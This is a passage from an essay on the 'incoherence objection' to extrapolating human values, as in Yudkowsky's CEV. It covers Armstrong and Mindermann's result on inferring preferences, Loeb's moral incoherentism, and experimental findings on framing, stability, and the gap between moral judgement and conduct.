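Refusing to deal with the person would be less helpful than any of these, as would bringing green peppers because the helper likes them, or giving pepperoni to a vegetarian because it would taste best. The person prefers all three toppings to green peppers, and certainly prefers pizza without poison, so the circular preferences don't affect most of what matters about the meal.

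Some of these methods do not work for moral views. Suppose the donor with circular preferences among the hospital, the school and the shelter is judging which of them most deserves her money. Offering her all three at once would produce a decision. But if she picked the hospital, she would still think the shelter had a better claim, so her decision would not resolve the contradiction in her view.

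Measuring enjoyment is worse. Someone may enjoy revenge more than forgiveness, but that is no reason to think revenge is right. Letting people choose for themselves works well for pizza because the person choosing is the one who eats it. But if someone has contradictory views about pushing a man off a bridge, letting her choose puts the whole risk on the man.

Of Arbital's methods, explaining the circle and asking again carries over best. A good teacher does this with P, D and S, and it is close to the method of reflective equilibrium. But if the donor's answer depends on how the circle is explained, Arbital's other methods are little help, except for the idea behind guarding against poison, which is to act on the preferences that the circle doesn't affect. The donor may have no stable view about which of the three most deserves her money and still be quite certain that it shouldn't go to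 a swindler.

Arbital treats CEV as a whole the same way. If people's extrapolated wishes fail to cohere on some subjects, the AI should leave those subjects alone. If they cohere on no subject, Arbital suggests that the extrapolation procedure is at fault, rather than the people. For example, an extrapolation that found no clear sense in which people want to avoid being killed by a paperclip-making machine would probably have misconstrued what they want.

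This reply is reasonable in that example, but the same reply could protect the theory from any evidence, because a defender could blame every failure on a badly chosen procedure. Arbital partly guards against this by warning a project not to try a dozen definitions of CEV until one gives an acceptable answer. The definition that finally passed would probably be the first whose remaining faults were all hidden.

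### When people act against their principles

A woman says that eating meat is wrong, and she buys meat pies every week. At least three explanations fit her purchases:

| Explanation | Her view of eating meat | What would make her words and conduct agree |
|---|---|---|
| Weak will | It is wrong, but she gives in to temptation | More self-control |
| Insincerity | It is fine, but she condemns it to please her friends | Honesty about what she thinks |
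| Ignorance | It is wrong, and she thinks the pies are vegetarian | Reading the label |

If her will is weak, telling her more about the pies will not change what she buys, but a version of her with more self-control would stop buying them. If she is insincere, more self-control will not make her like pies any less, and her stated principle does not belong in the extrapolation base. If she doesn't know what is in the pies, telling her would be enough to make her stop buying them. Her principle may also rest on ignorance. If she condemns meat only because of a false belief about how farmers treat animals, learning the truth would lead her to drop the principle and keep buying the pies.

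People also cannot always tell whether they themselves are sincere. Arbital describes someone who campaigns to outlaw green shoes and mistakenly believes that he does so out of goodness. If he could see a printout of his own emotions, he would find a good deal of bitterness towards people who wear green shoes, and he would change his mind about the ban.

When a person's stated principle conflicts with his inclinations, the principle should not always win. It wins in Yudkowsky's case of Fred and Steve, and most people would agree that it should. But a man may believe that he has a duty to return a runaway slave to her owner, and find that he can't bring himself to do it. Under a rule that always favoured stated principles, his mercy would count as weakness of will and be corrected.

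A commenter in the *CEV* discussion, writing about heroin addiction, proposes asking whether a person would be glad to have lost a desire if it were removed and very little else about him changed. The addict probably would be. The weak-willed woman would probably also be glad to lose her taste for pies, while the insincere woman would only miss it. But the test is less decisive than it seems, because it also applies to the principle. If the weak-willed woman lost her scruples and kept her appetite, she might be equally glad to be rid of the guilt. Someone still has to explain why losing the appetite counts as progress and losing the scruples as corruption. Another participant, who speaks for CEV in the discussion, admits to being unsure how to balance what people decide in words against their urges.

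### Telling values from errors

Watching the woman for longer would not settle the matter, even if she read the label and put the pie back, or bought pies only when her friends were away. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proves that even complete knowledge of someone's behaviour is not enough. The paper is about inverse reinforcement learning, in which a program is designed to infer what people want from what they do.

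They describe a person with three mathematical objects. Her policy, π, states what she does in every possible situation. Her reward function, R, represents her values by giving each action in each situation a score between −1 and 1. Her planner, p, is everything that leads from her values to her actions, including her reasoning, biases and lapses. It takes a reward function and produces a policy, so that

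p(R) = π.

The observer knows a person's policy π exactly and has to find her planner p and reward function R. For every reward function, some planner produces π, because one possible planner produces π whatever the reward function is. Anything a person does is therefore compatible with any values, provided that she is irrational in the right way.

Scientists usually deal with such problems by preferring the simplest explanation, but Armstrong and Mindermann argue that simplicity makes things no better. They measure it by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward function together. Three absurd explanations of the woman's shopping do very well on this measure:

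| Her planner | Her values | The woman it describes |
|---|---|---|
| Produces π regardless of her values | Every action scores 0 | She cares about nothing and acts from blind habit |
| Always takes the action with the highest immediate score | Whatever she does scores 1, and everything else 0 | She wants exactly what she does at every moment and never makes a mistake |
| Always takes the action with the lowest immediate score | Whatever she does scores −1, and everything else 0 | She hates everything she does and never gets anything right |

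Each of these needs little more than a description of her behaviour and a short instruction. No explanation could be much simpler, because anyone who has her planner and her values can work out her behaviour by applying one to the other. A sensible explanation, which separates her principles from her appetites and lapses, needs a longer program. It also has an opposite that is nearly as simple. If p and R fit her behaviour, so does a woman with the reverse of her values and a planner that reverses them again before acting. (Strictly, the length of a program depends on the programming language, and one could design a language in which the sensible explanation was the shortest. The argument assumes a reasonable language, and nobody has settled what makes one reasonable.)

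A helper who guesses wrongly could do great harm. Armstrong and Mindermann measure this by regret, the difference between how well the helper could have done by the person's real values and how well it does. They apply a theorem by Everitt and colleagues, which states that whatever policy π the helper follows,

max_R Reg(π, R) ≥ ½ max_{π′, R} Reg(π′, R).

There is always some possible set of values under which the helper's regret is at least half the greatest regret that any policy could produce under any values. Since behaviour rules out no values, the observer can't exclude that case.

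Resolving the problem requires a further assumption about what people value or how they go wrong, which Armstrong and Mindermann call a normative assumption. A common one is that people are noisily rational, meaning that they make random mistakes but choose better options more often. An observer who expects only random mistakes would see a weak-willed woman buy pies every week and wrongly conclude that she thinks she should. Other researchers assume particular biases, such as giving too much weight to immediate pleasures. An observer who assumed this bias could explain why she plans a vegetarian dinner in the morning and buys a pie in the evening. Armstrong and Mindermann also mention a later attempt to have a program learn people's planners, but this too requires an assumption, such as that the planners are close to noisily rational.

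Armstrong and Mindermann compare their result with Hume's claim that no statement about what ought to be follows from statements about what is. The comparison seems right, though the required assumptions need not be controversial. People constantly judge each other irrational and often agree, which Armstrong and Mindermann take as a sign that people already share such assumptions. Almost nobody believes, for example, that the woman at the pie counter hates everything she does.

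The theorem proves more than critics need in one respect, because the rival explanations include a set of values and its exact opposite and so, unlike the 59,049 repairs, do not share a large core. But it falls short as an argument for the incoherence objection because it has nothing to do with inconsistency. The behaviour of a vegetarian who has never eaten meat is compatible with her loving meat and always choosing badly. It is as hard to tell values from errors in saints and philosophers as in people who seldom think about ethics, so the theorem gives no reason to regard ordinary people as especially poor material.

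The theorem also matters less to theories that start from judgements than to those that start from conduct. The woman's statement that eating meat is wrong is also behaviour, but a theorist who follows Rawls makes the plausible normative assumption that calm and disinterested statements usually express what people think. Yudkowsky would add evidence from inside people's heads, which the theorem does not cover. Even with that evidence, someone would have to decide which of the things found in Fred's mind are his values and which are faults.

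### Whether moral talk has a subject

The student who believes that nothing is really wrong has a contradiction that affects all his moral opinions. The philosopher Don Loeb suspects that moral language in general is like this, a view he calls moral incoherentism. According to Sayre-McCord's *Moral Semantics and Empirical Enquiry*, Loeb's guess is that a study of how people really use words such as "right" and "wrong" would find that no coherent account of their meaning fits that use. It would also find that some people use these words to state facts and others do not, and that at least some are committed both to there being objective moral facts and to there being none. In that case, Loeb thinks, moral words are not about anything, just as "round square" doesn't name any shape.

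佐々木 (Sasaki), in *メタ倫理学における不整合主義* ("Incoherentism in Metaethics"), sets out Loeb's reasoning in more detail. People know the difference between a matter of fact, such as the Earth's being round, and a matter of taste, such as liking vanilla ice cream. They sometimes talk about morality as a matter of fact and sometimes as a matter of taste. So they are committed to both views of morality, and the conflict can occur between cultures, between individuals, or within one mind.

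Loeb thinks Jackson overlooked this possibility. When Jackson questioned his students about morality, some of them gave relativist answers, which he set aside because the students' readiness to argue about right and wrong contradicted them. Loeb sees no good reason to treat the relativism as the mistake. Perhaps the students were committed both to relativism and to the opposing view that their arguing implied. If so, an account that leaves out either commitment does not describe their morality.

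This is the strongest argument that there is nothing to extrapolate. A theorist can resolve a conflict about trolleys because "wrong" means the same in P as in the undisputed judgements. If "wrong" has no coherent meaning, that problem affects the 970 undisputed judgements as much as the other 30.

Michael Gill accepts much of Loeb's description but rejects his conclusion. Gill (2008), in *Meta-ethical variability, incoherence, and error*, uses "variability thesis" for the view that ordinary moral talk contains both fact-stating and other elements, with no principled reason to treat either as the real one. According to Sasaki, Gill thinks the different uses fall into separate "pockets", depending on the speaker, the topic and the context. He compares the word "happy", which can describe either a passing feeling or how well someone's whole life is going. Listeners easily tell which is meant,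 and nobody concludes the word is meaningless. Similarly, a man might talk about his own country's laws as if there were objective facts about justice, and about people in the distant past as if morality were relative to their time, without being confused in either conversation.

Loeb replies, according to Sasaki, that he doubts these pockets exist. If they did, people would have to understand that they were doing something different when they called a modern law unjust than when they called an ancient one unjust, and there is little reason to think they understand this. Sasaki also reports Walter Sinnott-Armstrong's objection that dividing morality into pockets makes it hard to explain how people reason from one topic to another. For example, someone who argues that ancient slavery was wrong, and that some modern labour contracts are therefore wrong too, seems to use "wrong" in the same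 sense both times.

Sayre-McCord questions whether ordinary usage matters as much as Loeb thinks. He imagines an agnostic who wonders whether there is an all-powerful creator, and who meets someone with careful evidence that most people now use "God exists" to mean that there is love and mystery in the world. The agnostic should word his question differently, but he has learnt nothing about whether there is a creator, and his question was not confused. In the same way, philosophers who ask what people are doing when they call an act wrong are asking about genuine moral thought, not about everyone who utters the word. If surveys found the chaos Loeb expects, Sayre-McCord thinks they might show only that fewer people engage in moral thought than we had assumed. He grants that the evidence could still support some form of incoherentism.

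Sasaki reports Loeb's reply that this would require a non-arbitrary criterion for genuine moral thought, and that each side in the present dispute can plausibly claim the standard use for itself. The reply has extra force when applied to extrapolation. Sayre-McCord's restriction may be harmless in a theory about what moral words mean, but a theorist who extrapolates a population's moral views while leaving out everyone whose usage is confused is relying on something like Rawls's competent judges, and the standard no longer comes from ordinary people in general.

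*Pluralistic Moral Reductionism* recommends handling questions about what is "right" or what someone "ought" to do by asking what the speaker means and then answering the question in that sense. Two people who argue about whether a falling tree makes a sound when nobody is there can settle their dispute this way, once they notice that one means vibrations in the air and the other means an experience of hearing. Many speakers don't know what they mean by moral words, and for them the essay proposes finding out which mental processes led them to ask. If this can be done, Loeb's evidence would show that moral words are used to talk about several different things, which again leaves too many ways to extrapolate rather than nothing to extrapolate. Variety alone doesn't support Loeb's conclusion, which requires confusion that remains after one has separated the speakers, topics and contexts. Loeb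 himself says that only further research can show whether there is that much confusion.

If he were correct, moral functionalism would be the most damaged, because it bases the meaning of "right" on beliefs that ordinary speakers share. CEV would be less affected because it starts from what people want and would choose. Someone who has never decided whether "cruelty is wrong" states a fact may still be certain that he doesn't want anyone to torture his children.

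## How consistent ordinary people's moral judgements and conduct are

The incoherence objection depends on the factual claim that people who seldom reason about ethics often contradict themselves and act against what they say. Researchers have tested this by describing the same choice in two ways, repeating a question after a week, asking people to defend their answers, and checking whether they act as they say. How much inconsistency they find depends heavily on the test, and the tests themselves produce some of it.

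### The same choice in different words

In 1981 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked people to imagine a disease that would kill 600 people if nobody acted. One group chose between a programme that would save 200 people and a gamble with a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. Another group chose between the same two programmes, described in terms of deaths. Under the first programme, 400 people would die, and under the second there was a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that all 600 would. In the first group, 72 per cent chose the certain outcome, compared with 22 per cent in the second group.

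Wording usually matters much less than this. *Valence framing effects on moral judgments* (McDonald, Graves and colleagues, 2021) combined 146 experiments with 49,564 participants. Each experiment described moral choices by their good outcomes in one version and by their bad outcomes in another. The size of the effect, d, is the difference between the average answers to the two versions divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely answers vary. In experiments that gave each version to a different group, the average d was 0.50. But small studies with weak results seemed to be missing from the published record, and when McDonald and colleagues allowed for them, the estimate fell to 0.22.

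If half of all people approve of an act under one wording, an effect of 0.50 means that roughly 69 per cent approve under the other, and an effect of 0.22 means that roughly 59 per cent do. The effect did not differ significantly between students and non-students, or between life-and-death cases and milder ones. Some studies find weaker effects. *Blame framing and prior knowledge influence moral judgments*, about the 1921 massacre in Tulsa, found no effect of wording alone, only an effect among participants who already knew something about the massacre.

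Group averages do not show how many individuals would change their answers. If approval rises from 50 to 59 per cent when a question is reworded, at least nine people in a hundred would answer differently, but there could be more, since changes in opposite directions cancel out. McDonald, Yin and colleagues criticise an earlier estimate, that about 80 per cent of moral intuitions survive a change of wording, for overlooking this. In *Do framing effects debunk moral beliefs?* (2019), they argue against the philosopher Joshua May that framing would be a problem for moral beliefs even if it had only a slight effect on a minority of them. In *Moral framing effects within subjects*, Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong recommend giving the same person both versions, which is the only direct way to find out who contradicts themselves.

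Some people who answer the two versions differently may have understood them differently. Someone who reads that 200 people will be saved may take this to mean at least 200, which would give him a reason to prefer that programme to one under which 400 people will die. McDonald and colleagues think that critics would have to show case by case that people understood the versions differently, and that different answers to versions that really are equivalent still show unreliability.

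The order in which people read two cases also affects how they judge them. Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012), in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, found that people were more likely to judge pushing a man off a bridge and diverting a trolley equally if they read about the push first. Most of the change was in their view of diverting the trolley. The order also affected which general principles they later endorsed, which makes it harder to use principles to correct judgements about cases.

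Psychologists once treated such results as part of a larger discovery that almost anything, such as a smell or a stray word, can influence people's judgements. The Experimental Philosophy Blog points out that many of the experiments on subtle cues have since failed to replicate, while research on framing has held up well. So wording does influence moral judgement, but there is now much less reason to think that every kind of trivial influence does.

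### Like cases judged apart and together

The trolley example in which a woman accepts P, D and S assumes that she has all three judgements in mind at once. In ordinary life, people usually judge one case at a time and may never compare their judgements. *Fallible but improvable* (2026) measured what happens when they do. In its main experiment, 1,313 people judged five pairs of morally equivalent cases on a six-point scale and then judged them again. At first, the two answers differed in 62 per cent of pairs. This somewhat overstates the conflict, because even a one-point difference counted as inconsistent. Where the answers differed, the average gap was about 1.7 points out of a possible five.

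| How people saw the cases the second time | Inconsistent pairs that became fully consistent | Average inconsistency at first (maximum 25) | Average inconsistency afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| One case at a time | 38% | 5.11 | 3.68 |
| Both cases on one screen | 52% | 5.10 | 2.98 |
| Both cases on one screen, after a question about their own consistency | 51% | 5.26 | 2.82 |

The average inconsistency across all pairs fell substantially in every group. Luck alone should have left it about the same, because unusually large gaps tend to shrink when people answer again, but some consistent pairs also become inconsistent. Seeing the cases together helped more than seeing them separately. The explicit question about consistency added little, and its extra effect was not statistically significant. Many people reduced an inconsistency without saying they had noticed one, and others admitted an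 inconsistency but did not reduce it.

People may need others to point out their contradictions. In *Do people better recognize inconsistencies in others’ moral judgments than their own?*, Luptakova, Galizzi and colleagues (2025) reported experiments with representative British samples of 814 and 1,623 people. Participants recognised inconsistency more often in other people's judgements than in their own. They spent longer checking other people's answers, but this explained only a fraction of the difference.

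Looking at two cases together can also change which belief a person gives up. On Mikhail's theory, people should keep their different verdicts about the bridge and the switch. But participants who considered the two problems together in Barak Corren et al. (2016) tended to drop the distinction between intended and incidental harm, and either approved of acting in both cases or condemned it in both. Landy, Lemli and colleagues, in *Moral preference reversals*, report six studies with 719 participants in which even the ranking of two actions could reverse depending on how people were asked to compare them. Presenting cases together therefore makes people more consistent, but it does not neutrally reveal a view they already held.

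Researchers can find inconsistency where there is none if they assume a principle that people do not hold. Luptáková (2025), in *Inconsistency in moral judgements*, asked 389 people, representative of the British population, which groups of patients a health service should treat. When the groups were equally large, 44 per cent did not always favour the more severely ill patients, although the usual principles for setting health priorities require this. Their answers conflicted with those principles, but these people contradicted themselves only if they accepted the principles.

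### From one week to the next

People often change their moral judgements when asked about the same case again. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022), in *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, asked 288 people about six dilemmas in which someone could sacrifice one person to save several others. Six to eight days later, the same people judged the same dilemmas again, with the characters renamed. About half of the ratings on a seven-point scale changed, and 14 per cent switched between "should do it" and "should not do it". The average correlation between the two sets of ratings was 0.66, where 1 would mean a perfect match and 0 no relation.

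How often people reversed their judgement varied a good deal between dilemmas. Twenty per cent did so about diverting poison gas away from five workers and towards one, but only 8 per cent did so about a surgeon who could kill a healthy patient for his organs. Almost half of the participants did not reverse their judgement on any of the six dilemmas.

A change of mind is not a defect if the person has found a good reason for it. But when 241 of the participants judged the dilemmas a third time, those who had changed their answers before were more likely to change them again. Only 16 per cent said that thinking about the cases or discussing them had changed their minds, and they accounted for less than a fifth of the reversals. The strangeness of dilemmas about trolleys and poison gas does not seem to explain the instability, because Rehren (2020), in *On the Stability of Moral Judgment Over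 Time*, found that people's agreement with general moral statements was about as stable as their judgements of dilemmas.

Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, asked participants the same questions many more times. In up to ten sessions over two weeks, participants chose which of two patients should receive the only available kidney. The patients differed in features such as how many years of life they would gain and how long they had been waiting. Six pairs came up repeatedly, sometimes with the patients on opposite sides of the screen from before. In the larger of two studies, 52 people completed enough sessions to be included in the analysis.

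People made their usual choice at least 99 per cent of the time for three pairs on which nearly everyone agreed, and 86 to 88 per cent of the time for three controversial pairs. A smaller study of 19 people gave similar results, though its hard pairs were rather less controversial and people made their usual choice on them more often, 90 to 95 per cent of the time.

Carelessness doesn't explain the difference, because people took longer over the answers that departed from their usual choice. Boerstler and colleagues estimated how much weight each participant gave to each feature of a patient, and used these weights to calculate how close each choice was for that person. Among the controversial pairs, closer choices were less stable. Much of the instability over kidneys seems to arise when people find two patients almost equally good candidates, and they can waver between those patients while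 still knowing that they would reject a clearly worse one.

They also fitted a statistical model to each session and used it to predict choices between all possible pairs of patients. Two models of the same person made the same prediction for about 83 per cent of pairs. When they ran an imaginary participant who always followed the same rule through the same procedure, the figure was still only 89 per cent. Most of the disagreement therefore came from having too few answers per session rather than from people changing their minds.

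### Missing opinions or noisy answers

In *The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics* (1964), the political scientist Philip Converse gave a gloomier explanation for unstable answers. He studied Americans who answered the same political questions in 1956, 1958 and 1960. One question was whether the government should leave electric power and housing to private business. He thought the changes in answers to it fitted a small group with settled opinions and a large group who answered almost at random. He estimated that less than a fifth of the public had a real and stable opinion on it, and he thought the others made up an answer because an interviewer wanted one.

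The other explanation is that most people do have opinions, but single questions measure them badly. Someone may misread a question, be unsure where "agree" ends and "strongly agree" begins, or think of an unusual example that day.

The rate at which people change their answers cannot decide between these explanations. Take the 14 per cent who reversed their judgements about a dilemma within a week, and for simplicity treat each answer as a yes or a no. Perhaps 72 per cent of people have a fixed opinion and the other 28 per cent toss a mental coin each time. Half of the coin-tossers, 14 per cent of everyone, will then give different answers on the two occasions. Or perhaps everybody has a fixed opinion and gives the wrong answer by mistake about 7.6 per cent of the time. The share who change is then

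2 × 0.076 × 0.924 ≈ 0.14.

A third round of questions can't distinguish the two explanations, because under either one 79 per cent of people would give the same answer all three times. The expected figures first differ in the fourth round, when about 75.5 per cent would have given the same answer every time if some people are choosing by coin toss, and about 73 per cent if everyone makes occasional mistakes.

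Asking the same question many times is more informative. Someone who tossed a coin for each of 20 answers would give their more common answer about 59 per cent of the time on average. Participants in the kidney study averaged 86 to 88 per cent on the controversial pairs, so most of them were not choosing at random. A few came close to 50 per cent, and Converse may well have been right about people like them.

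Stephen Ansolabehere, Jonathan Rodden and James Snyder proposed a different remedy in *The Strength of Issues* (2008). They averaged people's answers to many questions about the same broad subject, such as the government's role in the economy or moral issues, instead of repeating one question. Individual answers in American surveys were unstable, but the averages were much more stable, especially when they covered more questions. With enough questions, people's positions on the issues were nearly as stable as their party loyalty.

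The Spearman–Brown formula explains why this works. The reliability of a question, ρ, is the share of the variation in people's answers that comes from real differences between them, with the rest being random error. If k questions measure the same opinion equally well and their errors are independent, the reliability of the average is

ρₖ = kρ / (1 + (k − 1)ρ).

For ten questions with a reliability of 0.4 each, this gives

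ρ₁₀ = (10 × 0.4) / (1 + 9 × 0.4) = 4 / 4.6 ≈ 0.87.

Noise accounts for more than half of the variation in each answer, but only 13 per cent of the variation in the average of all ten. This is because the errors raise some answers and lower others, so they partly cancel out, while the person's opinion shifts all ten in the same direction.

An error that always pushes the same way does not cancel out. Suppose that a person's answer to question i is

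Xᵢ = T + b + Eᵢ,

where T is her opinion, b is a constant bias and Eᵢ is random error. The average of many answers approaches T + b, however many questions she answers. If a survey describes every policy by the lives it would save, averaging will produce a very steady record of how she answers when someone talks about saving lives. Using both wordings equally often gives a figure between the two, but nothing guarantees that this is what she really thinks.

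Some biases make a test's scores look more reliable. A man who judges foreigners more harshly than his own countrymen in all ten questions will have a highly reliable score, because a steady prejudice produces the same consistency as a steady conviction. Ansolabehere, Rodden and Snyder therefore have a good reply to the claim that most people have no opinions, but it doesn't answer the evidence on framing. Their averages are also little guide to what people think about any single question. A woman may, for example, be reliably conservative about sexual morality in general and still have no settled view about surrogacy.

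### Explaining one's own answers

Lars Hall, Petter Johansson and Thomas Strandberg used a conjuring trick to test how firmly people hold their moral opinions. In *Lifting the Veil of Morality* (2012), they had 160 volunteers fill in a paper survey on a clipboard about moral principles and current controversies. When a volunteer turned the page, some of the original statements stuck to the back of the clipboard, exposing statements that meant the opposite. Someone who had agreed that the government should forbid mass surveillance of e-mail would then see his agreement marked beside a statement that the government should permit it. The experimenter then asked him to read out and explain his answers.

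Two statements were reversed for each volunteer, and 69 per cent missed at least one change. Many then argued fluently for the opposite of what they had said a few minutes before.

Secretly changing a questionnaire that people have already marked produces one of the largest effects in the field, but the result is easy to misinterpret. Few people suspect that a sheet with their own marks on it has changed, and some may have assumed that they misread the question the first time. A few may have noticed and been too polite to say so. If most people had no view, their answers a week later should be close to random, and repeated surveys show that they are not. The trick is better evidence that people can invent reasons for a position they do not hold, and mistake these for the reasons they had, than that they have no view. Anyone who asks people to explain their judgements in order to discover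 their principles should expect some of the explanations to be invented in this way.

The psychologist Jonathan Haidt thought that people often have no reasons for their firmest moral judgements. In a small study from 2000, which he and his colleagues never formally published, students read about Julie and Mark, an adult brother and sister who sleep together once. They use two kinds of contraception, keep it secret and feel closer afterwards. Most students condemned this. When they mentioned birth defects or emotional damage, the interviewer pointed out that the story ruled these out. Many ended by saying that they knew it was wrong but couldn't explain why, which Haidt called moral dumbfounding.

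Edward Royzman, Kwanwoo Kim and Robert Leeman disputed this interpretation in *The Curious Tale of Julie and Mark* (2015). Many of their participants did not believe the affair would be harmless, even though the story said it was, and others thought incest was wrong in itself. After excluding everyone who held either view, they found hardly anyone who was dumbfounded. Cillian McHugh and colleagues later replied that people who cite a principle against harm often fail to apply it to similar cases, which suggests the principle did not produce their judgement.

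Even if Haidt is right, a dumbfounded person is not necessarily inconsistent, since people can also order adjectives consistently without being able to state the rule. The students would contradict themselves only if they also believed that harmless acts are never wrong, but that assumption usually came from the interviewer.

### Saying and doing

Daniel Batson and his colleagues studied the difference between what people call fair and what they do. In experiments published in 1997, each student had to assign one task to herself and another to a stranger. One task offered a chance to win raffle tickets, and the other was dull and offered nothing. Students were told that the stranger, who was in fact fictitious, would think the assignment was random. The experimenters suggested that tossing a coin would be fair, and provided one. In one experiment, about half of the students tossed it, but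 nine in ten of them still gave themselves the better task, the same proportion as among those who didn't toss it.

A fair coin would have given the students the better task half of the time. Some must have ignored the result, tossed again, or decided afterwards what heads had meant. In Batson's interpretation, they wanted to appear fair, even to themselves, without risking the worse task. In a later experiment, students who tossed the coin while facing a mirror assigned themselves the better task only about half of the time. The experiments used groups of only about ten, and the stakes were raffle tickets, but the difference between 50 and 90 per cent is far larger than typical effects of wording. Although the students mostly agreed about what fairness required, their conduct fell short of it.

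Eating meat gives a comparable case from everyday life. Eric Schwitzgebel and Joshua Rust surveyed American professors in *The Moral Behavior of Ethics Professors* (2014), and asked both what they thought of regularly eating the meat of mammals and whether they had eaten any at their last evening meal:

| Group | Thought it morally bad | Ate it at the last evening meal |
|---|---|---|
| Ethics professors | 60% | 37% |
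| Other philosophy professors | 45% | 33% |
| Professors in other subjects | 19% | 45% |

Asking professors about one recent meal is a better measure of their conduct than asking whether they are vegetarians, although some may still have lied or forgotten. Ethicists were about three times as likely as professors outside philosophy to condemn eating meat, but only eight percentage points less likely to have eaten it at that meal. The woman who condemns meat and buys pies every week would not be unusual among these professors. We can't tell from these figures how many of them were weak-willed and how many overstated their disapproval.

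### Consistent trade-offs

Economists use a stricter test of whether a person's choices are consistent, called the generalised axiom of revealed preference (GARP). They offer her many different budgets and check whether any single ranking could explain everything she chooses, rather than comparing her answers to two questions.

Suppose a woman has 40 tokens to divide between herself and a stranger. On Monday, a token is worth $3 if she keeps it and $1 if she gives it away. She keeps 5 tokens and gives 35, so she receives $15 and the stranger receives $35. On Tuesday, the values are reversed. She keeps 35 tokens and gives 5, so she receives $35 and the stranger receives $15.

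On Monday she could have produced Tuesday's result with about 27 tokens and had 13 left over, so her choice implies that she prefers $15 for herself and $35 for the stranger to Tuesday's result. On Tuesday she could have produced Monday's result for the same number of tokens, which implies the opposite preference. No stable ranking in which more money is better can explain both choices.

A person directly reveals a preference for x over y if she chooses x when she could have afforded y. She indirectly reveals that preference if a chain of such choices leads from x to y. GARP requires that if she has revealed a preference for x over y in either way, she never chooses y when x would have cost less. The economist Sydney Afriat proved in 1967 that choices from ordinary budgets pass this test exactly when some stable ranking could have produced them all.

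Passing the test is good evidence of consistency only if someone choosing at random would probably fail. With the two budgets above, the woman fails only if she keeps fewer than 10 tokens on Monday and more than 30 on Tuesday. If she chose at random, each would happen a quarter of the time, so she would fail one time in 16 and pass about 94 per cent of the time. Passing with only two budgets is therefore almost no evidence that her choices are consistent. The test is harder to pass by luck with more budgets, especially ones that cross each other in many places.

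James Andreoni and John Miller tested whether people's choices were consistent when they gave away real money in *Giving According to GARP* (2002). Their 176 participants divided tokens between themselves and an anonymous partner, most of them under eight different budgets. Random choices would have passed the test about 22 per cent of the time. Only 18 people failed, about one in ten, and most of those came close to passing. Almost a quarter of the participants kept everything for themselves, which is an easy way to be consistent, but about 87 per cent of the others also passed. In 2007 Raymond Fisman, Shachar Kariv and Daniel Markovits gave people 50 budgets each, a test that random choices would almost never pass, and most people's giving was still close to consistent.

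Ricardo Guzmán and colleagues tested moral judgements against the generalised axiom of revealed preference (GARP) in *A moral trade-off system produces intuitive judgments that are rational and coherent* (2022). In their dilemma, a country is certain to win a war but can end it sooner by bombing civilians. With no bombing, 6 million soldiers will die. If the bombing kills 4 million civilians, almost no soldiers will die, and intermediate amounts of bombing save some soldiers at the expense of some civilians. Participants said what would be morally right at different ratios of soldiers saved to civilians killed. Many chose a compromise. Their answers also changed with the ratio, and satisfied GARP far better than random answers would have.

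These results count against the idea that people's moral judgements are chaotic. But they are compatible with the evidence on framing, because the wording stayed the same while the numbers changed. Someone could have one stable ranking when she thinks about lives saved and another when she thinks about deaths, and pass the test under each description. Passing the GARP test also doesn't show that a ranking is any good, since a person who always gives every token to people of his own race would pass.

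People therefore seem most consistent when one option is clearly better by their own standards, or when they repeatedly weigh the same two considerations. Their judgements change little over time in easy cases and moderately in close ones, and ordinary changes of wording have a small effect on average. The largest failures occur when people have to notice a connection between cases they meet separately, explain why they judged as they did, or make a sacrifice to do what they say is right. Only the first of these mainly involves contradictory judgements, and people remove much of that inconsistency themselves when they see the cases side by side.

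### Whether training in ethics helps

If inconsistency came from a lack of practice in moral reasoning, moral philosophers should show less of it. In Schwitzgebel and Cushman's 2012 experiments, the order of the cases affected professional philosophers' judgements about as much as other people's.

Philosophers could object that a quick online survey does not test what they are good at, so Schwitzgebel and Cushman encouraged more careful thought in *Philosophers’ Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection*. They compared 497 people who had graduate degrees in philosophy with 921 academics from other fields. Half of the participants had to wait at least 15 seconds before answering and were told to consider arguments on both sides and other ways of describing the case. The cases were versions of the trolley problem and the disease problem, which many of the philosophers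 knew well.

The philosophers were still no less susceptible to wording or order than the other academics. Neither the delay nor the instructions reduced the effects. Philosophers who said they knew the problems, already had a stable opinion about them, or were experts on the subject did no better. Fifteen seconds is little time for reflection. The comparison group was also highly educated, so the experiment does not show how philosophers compare with people who left school at 16. But the philosophers were answering questions in their own subject and had been warned what to expect.

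According to Daily Nous' *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, later studies have confirmed these findings. However, Joachim Horvath and Alex Wiegmann tested ethicists and lay people for five well-known biases and found that ethicists had a slight advantage on some of them. Schwitzgebel and Cushman also mention evidence that philosophers do better than other people at simple mathematical problems with tempting wrong answers, and that philosophy graduate students are unusually good at evaluating arguments. But being good at arguments apparently does little to make a person's first reaction to a case more stable.

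Studies of conduct support the same conclusion. Schwitzgebel and Rust looked at eight issues, including voting, giving to charity and answering students' e-mails, and found that ethicists did not behave clearly better than other professors on any of them. The ethicists' behaviour matched their stated views unusually well on voting and unusually badly on charity. Philipp Schönegger and Johannes Wagner repeated the survey with 417 professors in German-speaking countries and got much the same results, except that ethicists there condemned eating meat more often and reported eating less of it.

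A theorist who started, as Ross did, from the convictions of thoughtful and educated people would therefore get different convictions, for instance about eating meat, but probably not much more stable ones. Rawls's restrictions on which judgements to use have more support. Discarding judgements that people feel unsure of, or on which competent judges disagree, would remove many of the close cases in which people, educated or not, change their answers from one day to the next.

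## Making one person's judgements consistent

A person who discards every judgement she feels unsure of may still find that the rest conflict, as the three about the trolley do. Sidgwick's *Methods of Ethics*, first published in 1874, is among the most thorough attempts to find out whether ordinary morality contains rules that could resolve such conflicts. Sidgwick admitted that ordinary people's moral opinions are "loose, shifting, and mutually contradictory", much as critics of extrapolation now claim. But he thought clear principles might still emerge from these opinions, and that only a fair trial would show whether they did. So he spent eight chapters stating the common rules as exactly as he could, trying not to add views of his own, and then asked whether any of the rules was self-evident.

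### Four tests and a promise

To count as self-evident, a rule had to pass Sidgwick's four tests:

- Its terms must be clear and precise.
- It must still seem self-evident after careful reflection.
- It must be consistent with every other rule that passes.
- Other people, whose judgement one has no more reason to doubt than one's own, must not deny it.

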